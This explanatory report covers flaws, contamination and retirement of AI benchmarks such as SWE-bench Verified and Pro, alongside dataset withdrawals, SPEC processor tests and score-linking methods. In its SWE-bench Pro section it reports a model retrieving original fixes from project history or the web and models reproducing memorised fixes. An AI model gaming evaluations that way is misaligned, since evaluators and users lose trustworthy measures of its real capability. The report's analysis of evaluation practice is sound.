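GPT-5.2 did, however, solve 31 flawed tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django, the project involved, had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1. A model could learn this from Django's release notes without any exposure to the benchmark, but it would have no such help with a new problem. If the record-holding model also solved 31 of the flawed tasks, the other 51 would still account for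 more than half of its failures.

The true number of flawed tasks may be higher, because OpenAI only audited tasks that o3 often failed. Some of the other 362 may have tests so weak that they accept a bad solution, and an audit of failures would miss those. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, put the share of flawed tasks at only 5% to 10%, reasoning that each project had accepted the original fix and that three people had reviewed every task. OpenAI's higher estimate is more convincing, because an accepted fix only shows that one solution was good, not that the tests would accept other good ones. OpenAI's engineers also had an advantage over the 2024 reviewers, since they could concentrate on tasks that a strong model kept failing. Guo's study of ImageNet similarly found that wrong labels were far more common among photographs that every classifier got wrong.

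### What the models remembered

OpenAI also checked for contamination. It gave GPT-5 the description, original fix and tests for each task, and had it question other models over 15 turns to find out what they remembered. Another model judged how much detail about the task they revealed. For the strongest cases, a further check confirmed that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its questions. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce either the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

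This is good evidence that the models had been trained on some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model had memorized or how much this raised its score. The company concluded that improvements on Verified "increasingly reflect" exposure during training, which is plausible but goes further than the published results. The flawed tasks are a stronger reason to stop using the test for the best models.

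### A harder replacement

OpenAI recommended that developers report scores on SWE-Bench Pro until better tests existed. Deng, Da and colleagues designed this benchmark to fix several of Verified's problems (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, in several programming languages. The original fixes change 107 lines across about four files on average, whereas 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need only one or two lines changed. People rewrote the task descriptions and added lists of requirements and the names of any functions the tests would look for.

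To limit contamination, the team published only 731 tasks. These come from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code. The team expected the licences to discourage companies from training on the tasks, though a licence can't physically prevent it. Another 276 tasks come from private code that the team bought from startups. The team kept the remaining 858 secret so it could later check whether models do better on the published tasks than on similar unseen ones.

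GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks but only 15.7% of the startup tasks. The startups' code may be harder to work with, or the models may have been more familiar with the public projects, but we can't tell which from these two figures.

When OpenAI checked for contamination, it found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro than on Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, also began tracking Pro on its public dashboard, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

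The day after OpenAI's February announcement, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported on a review of 100 random tasks, done with help from Claude. The most common problem was that the tests were too lenient. One task asks for users to be able to register without an email address, but the tests supply an email address every time, so they never check this. Another task's tests reject correct code, because the project's programmers had mistakenly made the "is not one of" operator do the same thing as "is one of", and the benchmark copied the tests from before they corrected it.

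### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The top score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of these tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents that could run the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI put the overall figure at about 30% and retracted its recommendation of Pro. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so more tasks may be broken.

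OpenAI's post does not mention the "noise ceiling" of about 70% that Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, attributes to OpenAI. The top score was already 80.3%, which no model could have reached if 30% of the tasks were impossible.

Part of the explanation is that OpenAI's two audits counted different tasks as broken. The February audit looked for tasks whose tests reject good solutions. The July audit also counted tasks whose tests are so weak that incomplete solutions can pass. Weak tests raise scores, so the table excludes those tasks when calculating the ceiling, using OpenAI's figures for how often weak tests were the main problem.

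| | Agents and a researcher | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Mainly because the tests were too weak | about 30 | about 69 |
| Broken for other reasons | about 170 | about 180 |
| Highest score without passing any of these | 76.7% | 75.4% |

These limits are below 80.3%, which is about 587 tasks. To reach that score, even a model that passed every sound task and every task with weak tests must have passed another 26 to 36 tasks with strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions. It could sometimes do so fairly, for example by guessing the name that the original programmer chose. It could also remember the original fix or look it up.

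Hyrax reports evidence from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, that models looked up fixes. In a June 2026 study, Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the project's stored history or the web in 63% of the tasks it solved at its highest setting. When Cursor blocked both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

The retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but blocking them lowered the score by only 14. The model could apparently pass about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer, either by solving them or from memory. The final score of 73.0% is just below the limits in the table.

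### Scores that companies kept reporting

Verified remained in use after OpenAI's request in February. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7 that spring, it reported results on Verified, along with Pro and a multilingual version. In a footnote to *Claude Opus 4.7*, Anthropic says its checks found signs of memorisation in some problems from all three, but that the new model's lead over Opus 4.6 remains when those problems are left out. On the full set of Pro problems, that lead was 10.9 points, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. The footnote doesn't give the number of suspicious problems or the scores without them, and it doesn't cover the lead over other companies' models.

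OpenAI stopped using Verified, but it reported Pro scores in *Introducing GPT-5.5*, published on April 23, 2026. According to Ganhotra, an asterisk beside the results pointed to a note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". He points out that the companies knew enough to add footnotes to their scores but kept publishing them.

By autumn, the launches gave more prominence to other results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, lists Terminal-Bench 4.0, which measures work with a computer's command line, among its headline tests. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), about the November 17 launch, gives a coding comparison from FrontierCode 2.0. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November 9, opens with completed projects, such as software migrations and a formal proof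 of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. SWE-bench seems to have lost its place as the headline coding score, though a company can stop advertising a score and still include it in a table of results.

SWE-bench's own website still offers a leaderboard for Verified. Epoch AI also still lists the test, but now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It runs only the 484 tasks that work reliably on its computers.

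FrontierCode is closer to what OpenAI asked for in July, when it called for tests that experienced developers write specifically for AI models. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), open-source maintainers wrote the grading criteria for the original version, and the new one builds on that method. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. Six models that had scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on version 1.1 scored between 23.9% and 45.5% on version 2.0, so the harder test separated them better. Their order also changed, with SWE-2 falling from third to last. However, Cognition sells an AI coding agent, so this test also comes from a company with a commercial interest in the results.

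### Whether companies drop tests they are losing

When OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro, some people suspected it was a sore loser. The headline of an article on the Chinese news site Sina, *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), calls the withdrawal a possible double standard because a rival model, Grok 4.5, had just overtaken OpenAI. The article also quotes a commenter who joked that OpenAI changes the exam when it can't bear to lose.

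This suspicion has some support besides the timing. In the GPT-5.5 results, the asterisk about memorisation was on the one coding test where OpenAI trailed, scoring 58.6% against 64.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI also hasn't published its verdicts on individual tasks from either audit, so outsiders can't check them. It did release all of the reviewers' ratings in 2024.

But those same results show that OpenAI was willing to publish a Pro score that put it behind Anthropic more than two months before it rejected the test. An audit in which five engineers reviewed each of 286 tasks also takes time to organise, so it probably wasn't a quick response to Grok 4.5. Most importantly, others had found serious problems first, with the LessWrong post appearing in February and Cursor's study in June. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*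 reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent company that ranks models, had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Pro's faults therefore seem real, whatever OpenAI's motives. OpenAI's position in the ranking may still have affected when it looked for or announced them. A company that leads on a test has less reason to pay for an audit of it, which is a problem if most audits come from the companies being ranked.

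### Ganhotra's audit trail

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" to make such disputes easier to settle. Anyone who publishes a ranking would also have to publish how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require and what they did to limit leaks. If part of the test is cleaner than the rest, they would also publish a second score for that part.

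The second score could have made a large difference for Verified. Without the 82 flawed tasks, 418 remain. The record of 80.9% would rise to about 97% if the record-holding model had failed every flawed task, or to about 89% if it had solved 31 of them, as GPT-5.2 did. In either case, readers would have seen that the test had little room left to measure improvement.

Ganhotra wants the rule to also cover companies' private tests. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal test Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but gave no results for other companies' models. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI also disclosed nothing about how it built or checked the tasks. OpenAI could explain this without releasing the tasks.

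An audit trail has limits, though. Publishing the unstated details that the tests require would help honest readers, but developers could also use them to train models to pass. Verified was also released with much of what Ganhotra asks for, including a detailed account of the review and every reviewer's ratings, yet all 82 flawed tasks had passed that review.

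## Retiring a benchmark, and whether use then stops

OpenAI could ask other companies to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, but it couldn't retire the test for everyone. In 2025, San Joaquin and colleagues had proposed a formal procedure for such cases that covers when to retire a benchmark, who may do so and how to tell its users.

### Seven reasons to retire a test

San Joaquin and colleagues list seven reasons for retiring a benchmark, including saturation, contamination, a high rate of labelling errors and statistical bias. An example of statistical bias is a test for spotting anomalies in which nearly all the items are normal.

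The other three reasons concern tests that no longer suit their purpose. The task may be obsolete. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, for example, gives unscrambling words as much weight as causal reasoning. The test may also rest on an assumption that no longer holds. In the "needle in a haystack" test, a model has to find a single fact in a long text, while many real applications need it to find and combine several. The last reason is semantic drift, in which the meaning of a task or its labels changes.

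If some of a benchmark's items have leaked or have wrong labels, its creators can remove or correct them and keep the rest. This partial retirement is close to a refresh. A benchmark usually needs full retirement if its task is obsolete or it relies on a false assumption.

San Joaquin and colleagues deliberately set no numerical thresholds. They compare their criteria to case law, with decisions about earlier benchmarks guiding later ones. This approach is flexible, but it doesn't settle hard cases. Whether a test counts as saturated can depend on a single setting, as it did in Akhtar and colleagues' index, so two panels that both followed the criteria could reach opposite decisions about many of the same tests. A panel could reduce such disagreement by publishing its measure and cutoff before it looks at any benchmark.

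### Assessment, reporting and notification

The first of the procedure's three steps is assessment, in which someone regularly checks how close scores are to the ceiling, reads published criticism and asks users about problems. Creators know their benchmark best, but some have moved on or don't want to retire it. Government agencies, industry groups or public-interest organisations could then retire it instead. They would have to let the creators appeal, and San Joaquin and colleagues want a board of independent experts involved.

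The second step is a report that gives the evidence, identifies the affected parts of the benchmark and sets a date. It should also name a replacement if there is one, explain how to interpret old scores, and allow continued use for purposes such as research on benchmarks themselves. The third step is a notice, which should appear wherever the creators originally published the benchmark. Catalogues should also mark the benchmark, much as journals mark retracted articles.

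As an illustration, San Joaquin and colleagues wrote a fictional report on the original SWE-bench, based on the faults that OpenAI's reviewers found in 2024. The report announces a partial retirement in May 2025, effective that November, and advises users to switch to SWE-bench Verified. That advice would soon have been out of date, because OpenAI abandoned Verified three months after the November date. A replacement benchmark therefore needs to be checked as carefully as the one it replaces.

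San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the European Union's AI Office could implement the procedure, starting with tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make biological or chemical weapons. They argue that the EU's AI Act already gives the Office a role in managing evaluations and supplementing benchmarks. The Office would keep a list of retired benchmarks, publish its reasons and notify national authorities. Companies selling models in the EU would then have to update their documentation by a set date.

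They also suggest that regulators could block access to models that companies have tested on retired benchmarks. This seems too harsh if a company has also used a current test, because the old score then does little harm. Requiring a score on a current test and a warning beside the old one would make more sense.

### Face datasets after their withdrawal

Some of the best evidence on whether withdrawing a benchmark ends its use comes from collections of pictures of people. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan followed two that their creators took down in April 2019 after an investigation raised ethical concerns. MS-Celeb-1M was a Microsoft collection of face images from the web, many showing private individuals. DukeMTMC contained videos recorded on Duke University's campus for research on tracking people across cameras.

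The team collected papers that cited either dataset or a known derivative, meaning a dataset or trained model built from it. One team member then read about a fifth of these papers to see which had used the data.

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or a derivative | 1,404 | 1,393 |
| Papers in the sample | 276 | 275 |
| Sampled papers that used the data, all years | 179 | 114 |
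| Uses in sampled papers published in 2020 | 54 | 73 |

If the rest of the papers were similar, researchers used MS-Celeb-1M about 270 times and DukeMTMC about 370 times in papers published the year after the withdrawal. The true numbers are probably higher, because the team could not find every derivative. But some of the researchers had probably begun their work before April 2019. Nobody knows how many papers would have used the data without the withdrawal, so the study shows that use continued but does not show whether the withdrawal had any effect.

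Most of the continued use was through derived datasets. In an earlier count, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same researchers found at least 135 papers published after June 2019 that used DukeMTMC data, at least 116 of which used a derived dataset. The most popular derivative, DukeMTMC-ReID, consists of cropped pictures for testing whether a system can recognise the same person again. It was still free to download, although the team could no longer find a copy of the original dataset.

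MS-Celeb-1M remained available in more forms. The original was still on file-sharing sites, and the team also found five derived datasets containing its pictures and 20 online repositories with models trained on it. Someone who downloads such a model uses the data without seeing it. The dataset's licence did little to limit this. It allowed only non-commercial research, but just 3 of the 21 repositories the team had originally identified passed on that restriction.

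Many users may also not have known that they should stop. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) compared six datasets that their creators had fully or partly withdrawn. Three, including both in the table, disappeared from their websites without explanation. When a newspaper asked Microsoft about MS-Celeb-1M, the company said only that "the research challenge is over". Of the six, only Tiny Images' creators told people not to use the dataset and to delete their copies.

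Tiny Images continued to circulate after its creators withdrew it in 2020 over offensive labels and pictures and clearly asked people to stop using it. CIFAR-10, a benchmark made from it, also continued to circulate.

### How far this applies to stale tests

These withdrawals were mostly about privacy or offensive content, but researchers also keep using data after someone finds a technical fault. Luccioni and colleagues describe a study which found that up to 10% of the test images in the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets had near-copies in the training data. The researchers who found the duplicates replaced them and released a clean version, but many others kept using the original.

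Stale tests also stay in use as parts of other benchmarks. Someone who runs SQuAD's questions as part of GLUE, for instance, could easily miss a warning on SQuAD's own page. And a test that is merely out of date doesn't lead to lawsuits or newspaper investigations, so researchers have less reason to give it up than they had with the face datasets.

San Joaquin and colleagues point out that developers of leading models now mostly use benchmarks for testing, not training. A developer can run a new test on an existing model straight away, but has to retrain the model to replace a training dataset. This should make a stale test easier to replace, though it doesn't remove lock-in.

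Retiring a benchmark also has a different aim from withdrawing photographs taken without consent. Any further use of those photographs may do harm, so every surviving copy matters. A stale benchmark does harm mainly when people misread its scores, and some old tests remain useful for historical comparisons or trials of small models. Retirement can therefore succeed even if thousands of people still have the files, as long as they stop presenting the scores as evidence about the best current systems.

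Removing the files could be counterproductive. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of a huge public collection of captioned images, calls the closing of datasets after such audits "often a step backwards" because it does little about the underlying problems. Outside researchers also lose access to the evidence. It is usually better to leave a stale test's files up with a clear warning.

### Processor tests with an end date

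Computer hardware companies have routinely retired benchmarks for decades. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, or SPEC, is a non-profit founded in 1988 whose members include manufacturers, universities and researchers. Its best-known product is a set of programs that measures how fast a computer does heavy calculation. SPEC has released seven versions since 1989, the latest of which, CPU 2026, came out in May 2026 to replace CPU 2017.

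The old version was still popular. By April 2026, SPEC had published over 51,000 CPU 2017 results on its website. Instead of waiting for interest to fade, SPEC set a timetable:

| Period in 2026 | Results SPEC accepted for its website |
|---|---|
| May to August 10 | Either version, separately |
| August 10 to November 2 | CPU 2017 only together with CPU 2026 results for the same machine |
| After November 2 | CPU 2026 only |

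SPEC tackled lock-in directly in the middle period by requiring every company that wanted to publish a score on the old version to supply one on the new version too. SPEC says it did this to fill its website with scores on the new version.

SPEC retired CPU 2017 on November 17, 2026. SPEC no longer provides technical support for the benchmark or publishes new results, though companies can still use the programs internally. They may also publish scores elsewhere if they follow the rules and state clearly that the benchmark is retired. According to SPEC's *Retired Benchmarks*, old results usually stay online for historical purposes. It is too early to know how much public use of CPU 2017 will continue.

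SPEC kept some programs from CPU 2017 in CPU 2026, with newer code or different workloads. It dropped others because it couldn't update them or because they added little information. MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for AI hardware, is changed in smaller steps and more often. For example, in the June 2025 round of training tests, a task based on a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, replaced one based on GPT-3.

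SPEC can enforce its timetable because it sells licences for its benchmarks and runs the website where companies want their results to appear. Most creators of AI benchmarks give the files away and don't control where results are published, so anyone can run the test and put the score in a paper or an advertisement. The nearest equivalent to SPEC is the operator of a popular leaderboard, who can at least stop accepting results.

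### The end of the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face ran such a leaderboard for language models that anyone can download. In *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the company reported more than 2 million visitors in ten months and announced that it was replacing the first set of tests with a harder one. It wrote that the old tests had become overused and too easy after a year of intense use.

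The second version lasted less than a year. In March 2025, a post by burtenshaw on Hugging Face's site described the leaderboard as "completed, retired, dead" and recommended community-built alternatives. The first was Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' judgments. The reasons given for the 2024 change, overuse and saturation, would eventually apply to almost any fixed set of tests, but the post presents the 2025 closure more as a handover to newer leaderboards.

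Closing a leaderboard doesn't stop developers from running its tests and publishing the scores themselves. But it does remove a place where thousands of models were scored with the same set-up, which makes the remaining scores harder to compare.

Hugging Face still provides the old results in its *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*. But after the 2024 change, one user complained on its forum that they relied heavily on the old leaderboard and couldn't find it, even though the announcement and the documentation both gave its location. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research non-profit, similarly announced in a notice on its *Leaderboards* page that it would archive its leaderboards in mid-May 2025, keeping past results visible but accepting no new ones.

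### Version labels, warnings and submission rules

The sites that host datasets could also do more to tell users about faults. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) gives several examples from the University of California, Irvine's collection. One is Iris, a small table of flower measurements that researchers have used for years to test classifiers. Several versions with different values were in circulation, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

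The documentation for the 1994 German Credit dataset mixed up the categories of eight variables, listing tenants as home owners, for example. Ulrike Groemping traced the correct categories and donated a repaired version in 2019, but the faulty one had already spread widely through the literature. A correction under a new name is easy to miss if the old page doesn't point to it.

Longjohn and colleagues want repositories to assign a new version number whenever a file changes, record what changed and name someone who will answer questions. When creators retire a dataset, its page should stay up and show the reasons. Papers With Code did something like this for Tiny Images, with a prominent notice that nobody should use the dataset. The site has since closed, so warnings also need to be hosted somewhere that will stay online.

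One solution is a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that leads to a dataset's record even if the files move or disappear. Journals have long used DOIs for articles, but Luccioni and colleagues cite research that found only about 3% of computer-vision datasets had one. They also propose a central register of retired datasets, run by a leading conference or a professional association. Creators would file a six-part report there, covering the reasons for the retirement, a plan for carrying it out, a way to appeal, a timetable, rules for later access and a check before publication.

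For that check, authors would have to confirm that their paper uses no retired dataset, or show that they have permission. Peng and colleagues similarly recommend that conferences make authors name their datasets, justify the choice and check for retractions. It isn't always clear which datasets a paper used, and the team could not work this out in 42 of 446 cases.

A milder rule might work better for stale tests than a ban like the one Menzies introduced for the old PROMISE data. Journals could accept a score on a retired test if the paper clearly labels the test as retired and also reports a score on a current one, much as SPEC did during its transition. Authors could still compare their work with old results, and other researchers would have more scores on the current test to compare with.

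All of this takes work that someone has to pay for. Some repository operators see their role only as storage and don't review uploads. A register also has to stay accurate for years, so Luccioni and colleagues want a large, well-funded institution to run it.

### Costs and disputes

Retiring a benchmark makes it harder to compare new results with earlier ones. SPEC says there is no formula for converting CPU 2017 scores into CPU 2026 scores, because the programs, data and rules all differ. In its tests, machines that did well on one version often did well on the other, but the correlation was "far from perfect". SPEC therefore forbids direct comparisons between major versions, except for historical comparisons under special rules. The months of paired results partly make up for this by showing how the same machines score on both versions.

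A new test can also cost more or take longer to run. CPU 2017 cost $1,000 for most new customers and $50 for universities. CPU 2026 costs $3,000 but is free for accredited universities, according to heise online's *Most important server CPU benchmark gets an update after 9 years*. The equipment may still cost more, because SPEC (2026) quadrupled the memory for one group of tests to 64 gigabytes. On one example machine, a full run of another group took 27.4 hours instead of 9.7.

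In AI research, small groups would also have to rerun earlier methods on the new test. Whoever retires the old benchmark could help by giving several months' notice and publishing scores for the best-known methods on its replacement.

Another question is who should decide when to retire a benchmark. SPEC's processor committee includes AMD, Intel, Arm and Nvidia, whose products its benchmarks compare. This is a conflict of interest, but the members are also rivals, so each has a reason to object if another bends the rules. SPEC has also acted against a powerful member. TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* reports that SPEC rejected more than 2,600 results for Intel chips because a version of Intel's compiler, the software that prepares programs to run, had a shortcut aimed at one test.

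A committee of AI companies could work in a similar way, but the few companies with leading models might agree to drop a test that makes them all look bad. Including outside experts on the committee would make this harder, especially for safety tests, where companies may share an interest in looking good. A government agency would be more independent of the companies, but it might lack the expertise or take so long that the next test is stale by the time the agency acts.

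Retirement can also serve a company's competitive interests, as some people suspected when OpenAI turned against SWE-bench Pro. Published evidence, an appeal process and a timetable fixed in advance would help outsiders judge such decisions. SPEC announced its retirement dates with the new version, months before anyone knew who would lead the old ranking when it closed. AI benchmarks age less predictably than processor tests, so a fixed end date may come too early or too late, but creators could at least commit to a review date.

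## Refreshing a test while keeping scores comparable

Unlike retiring a benchmark, refreshing it can preserve some comparison with its old scores, if someone works out how scores on the new items relate to scores on the old ones. The main ways to refresh a test differ in how much they replace and how much work they take:

| Method | What changes | How often | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the answer key | Faulty items only | Usually once | Experts' time to check each item |
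| Issue a new test set | All items | Usually every year | Writing and judging new items |
| Add dated questions | Some items at a time | Monthly, if all goes to plan | Collecting questions and rerunning models |
| Collect questions that fool current models | New items, in rounds | As models improve | Paying for failed attempts as well as successful ones |
| Release a harder successor | All items, sometimes the task itself | When scores near the ceiling | Designing the test and trying it on people |

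### Correcting the answer key

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The experts judged whether the question and answer options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the answer key named that option. More than 9% of the 5,700 questions failed. The team estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions would fail.

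The checked set, MMLU-Redux, marks the faulty questions, but at first it didn't correct MMLU's wrong answers. Testers could leave the faulty questions out, which made a large difference in the worst-affected subjects. Ten leading models scored 55% to 60% on virology with the faulty questions included and 86% to 93% without them.

The rankings changed too. Llama 3.1 405B went from 16th in virology to first, but it was 16th on a public leaderboard with dozens of models and first in a comparison of only ten. Because 57 of the 100 virology questions were faulty, only 43 were left. Four models tied for first place with 40 right, and the last of the ten had 37. The correction gave a much better estimate of the models' accuracy in virology, but it left too few questions to rank them.

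Corrections take little work to adopt, because testers can rescore saved answers without running any model again. Even so, most people ignore the corrections to ImageNet. The MMLU experts also disagreed about some questions. Gema and colleagues measured how well three annotators agreed on whether a question had an error, using a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 1.0 for formal logic but only 0.67 for virology.

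### New questions every year or every month

Some fields replace the whole test on a schedule. WMT, a yearly competition in machine translation, and TREC, the programme for testing search methods, give participants new material each year. Everyone in a given year works on the same items, so their scores are comparable with each other but not with those from other years. Translation researchers have long accepted this. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, point out that nobody expects a score on WMT's 2016 test to be comparable with one on its 2014 test.

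*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) puts a date on every question so that testers can score a model using only problems published after its training data ends. Its 511 problems come from programming contests held between May 2023 and May 2024.

Comparing scores by problem date revealed some likely contamination. Mistral's Codestral solved 36.5% of the problems from before February 2024 and 28.3% of the later ones. One DeepSeek model solved about 60% of the May 2023 problems from the contest site LeetCode and almost none of those from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. The monthly figures are rough because each month had only about 20 LeetCode problems. But GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable drop, so the later problems were probably not much harder. Scores on problems from another site, AtCoder, were also fairly steady.

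This method works only while someone keeps adding problems. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, the latest public release in July 2026 was still version 6, whose problems end in April 2025. *USA* (2026), a September paper on training language agents, uses that version and tests on a recent window of problems, a common way to limit overlap with training data. However, a model trained on text from after April 2025 could have seen problems from any window in version 6.

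The test has also saturated. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, says on its *LiveCodeBench* results page that it no longer runs the test on new releases. On September 1, 2026, the best score on that page was 90.5%, and GPT-5 Mini scored four points higher than the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes a more detailed plan for maintaining a mixed test. Its developers intended to replace about a sixth of the 1,000 questions each month, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, and to keep new questions private for a month. To limit the work, they would keep no more than about 50 models on the leaderboard and run them on about 200 questions each month.

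After each of the first two updates, the ranking was almost unchanged, with a correlation above 0.997. Some of this stability is expected, because most of the questions hadn't changed. The first update only added 90 questions, and the second replaced 132. Average scores fell by about 1.2% among models tested on every version. Since the models were the same, the drop reflects harder questions.

LiveBench came out in June 2024, and the team had completed only these two updates by late November. But the leaderboard remained in use, and *Position* collected scores for 58 models from it in 2026. Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular refreshes, but LiveBench's top scores were among the most closely grouped in their study.

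### Questions that fool current models

Dynabench, a platform from Facebook's AI researchers and several universities, collects examples that current models get wrong. A person writes an example and sees at once whether the model fails on it. Other people then check that the example is fair. Another round begins once the team has trained a stronger model, often on the new examples.

Asking people to write examples that fool a model produces hard tests. Models that scored over 90% on SNLI couldn't get above 50% on the second and third rounds of a similar task built this way. Each validated example also costs more, about $1.00 by Kiela and colleagues' estimate, compared with $0.50 for SNLI. The cost rises as models improve, because more attempts to fool them fail. In the later rounds of the similar task, online workers fooled the model less than a tenth of the time.

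Scores on such items are hard to interpret. Suppose two models each answer 70% of ordinary questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. If people collect only questions that the first model gets wrong, the first model scores 0% on the new test and the second still scores 70%, although they are equally good. Kiela and colleagues suggest collecting questions with several different models, and testing on all earlier rounds and good fixed tests as well as the newest round. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) adds that a test full of questions chosen this way may give too much weight to rare cases.

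Kiela and colleagues expected changes to the benchmark to be the main obstacle to adoption. A year later, *Dynatask* (2022) listed various research projects on the platform, including one on quiz questions. One group used the leaderboard and evaluation service but had not yet collected data there.

### Linking an old version to a new one

Designers of school exams have the same problem, since each year's questions are a little easier or harder than the last. Their usual solution is to estimate ability and difficulty separately. The simplest formula for this is the Rasch model, which gives the probability of a correct answer as

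P = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability and b is the item's difficulty. If they are equal, the system has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A system that scores 80% on items of difficulty 0 has an ability of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. On items one unit harder, it should score about 60%, so a 20-point drop need not mean the system has become worse.

The same increase in difficulty takes different amounts off different scores:

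| Score on the old items | Ability | Expected score on items one unit harder | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 | 87.5% | 7.5 points |
| 80% | 1.39 | 59.5% | 20.5 points |
| 60% | 0.41 | 35.6% | 24.4 points |

The strongest systems lose the fewest points here, as they did on the rebuilt ImageNet test, so adding a fixed number of points to every new score would be wrong.

The formula requires an estimate of how much harder the new items are. One way to get it is to run the same system on both versions. If the system scores 80% on the old test and 60% on the new one, the new items are about one unit harder. A later system that scores 75% on the new test then has an ability of about 2.1, which corresponds to 89% on the old test. A reader who compared its raw score of 75% with the first system's 80% would think the later system was worse.

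The other way is to keep some old items in the new test. If a system gets 90% of the old items right and 75% of the new ones, the new ones are about 1.1 log-odds units harder. This works even if nobody can run the earlier systems any more.

Contamination can spoil either link. If a system has memorised some of the old items, the new ones will look harder than they are, and the estimate of the system's ability will be too high. The best systems for linking were trained before either set of items was public. Using several systems also helps, because a single system's score of 60% on 200 new questions could easily be off by 7 points in either direction through luck.

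### Linking the ARC-AGI versions

ARC-AGI, a 2019 benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles, has had two successors. In each of the original puzzles, a system sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps this format, but its puzzles need more steps of reasoning. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists a wider useful range of scores among the new version's aims. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds on average for a puzzle from the first version and about 300 for one from the second.

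ARC Prize publishes scores on both versions for the same models, so we can try the Rasch formula on real results. The last column below is the difference in difficulty that each model's two scores imply.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Fall | Implied difference in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 53.5% | 10.3% | 43.2 points | 2.3 |
| Beam 1.0 | 74.0% | 23.5% | 50.5 points | 2.2 |
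| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 27.7 points | 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.5% | 60.4% | 34.1 points | 2.4 |

For 19 of the 21 listed models that scored below 95% on the first version, the implied difference is between 1.5 and 2.5 units. That is consistent enough for a rough conversion, but not for distinguishing two models with similar scores. The formula also wrongly assumes that all the puzzles in a version are equally hard.

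The same calculation fails between ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. The implied difference is 5.8 units for Muse Spark Open but 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and GPT-6 scored higher on the newer test than on the older one. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, in which a system has to discover the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people. A single number for ability can't link two tests that measure such different things, so ARC-AGI-3 is better understood as a new benchmark than as a refresh of ARC-AGI-2.

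### Putting many tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index extends this kind of linking to dozens of tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They predict the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Rasch model. The extra term α allows scores to rise more steeply with capability on some benchmarks than on others.

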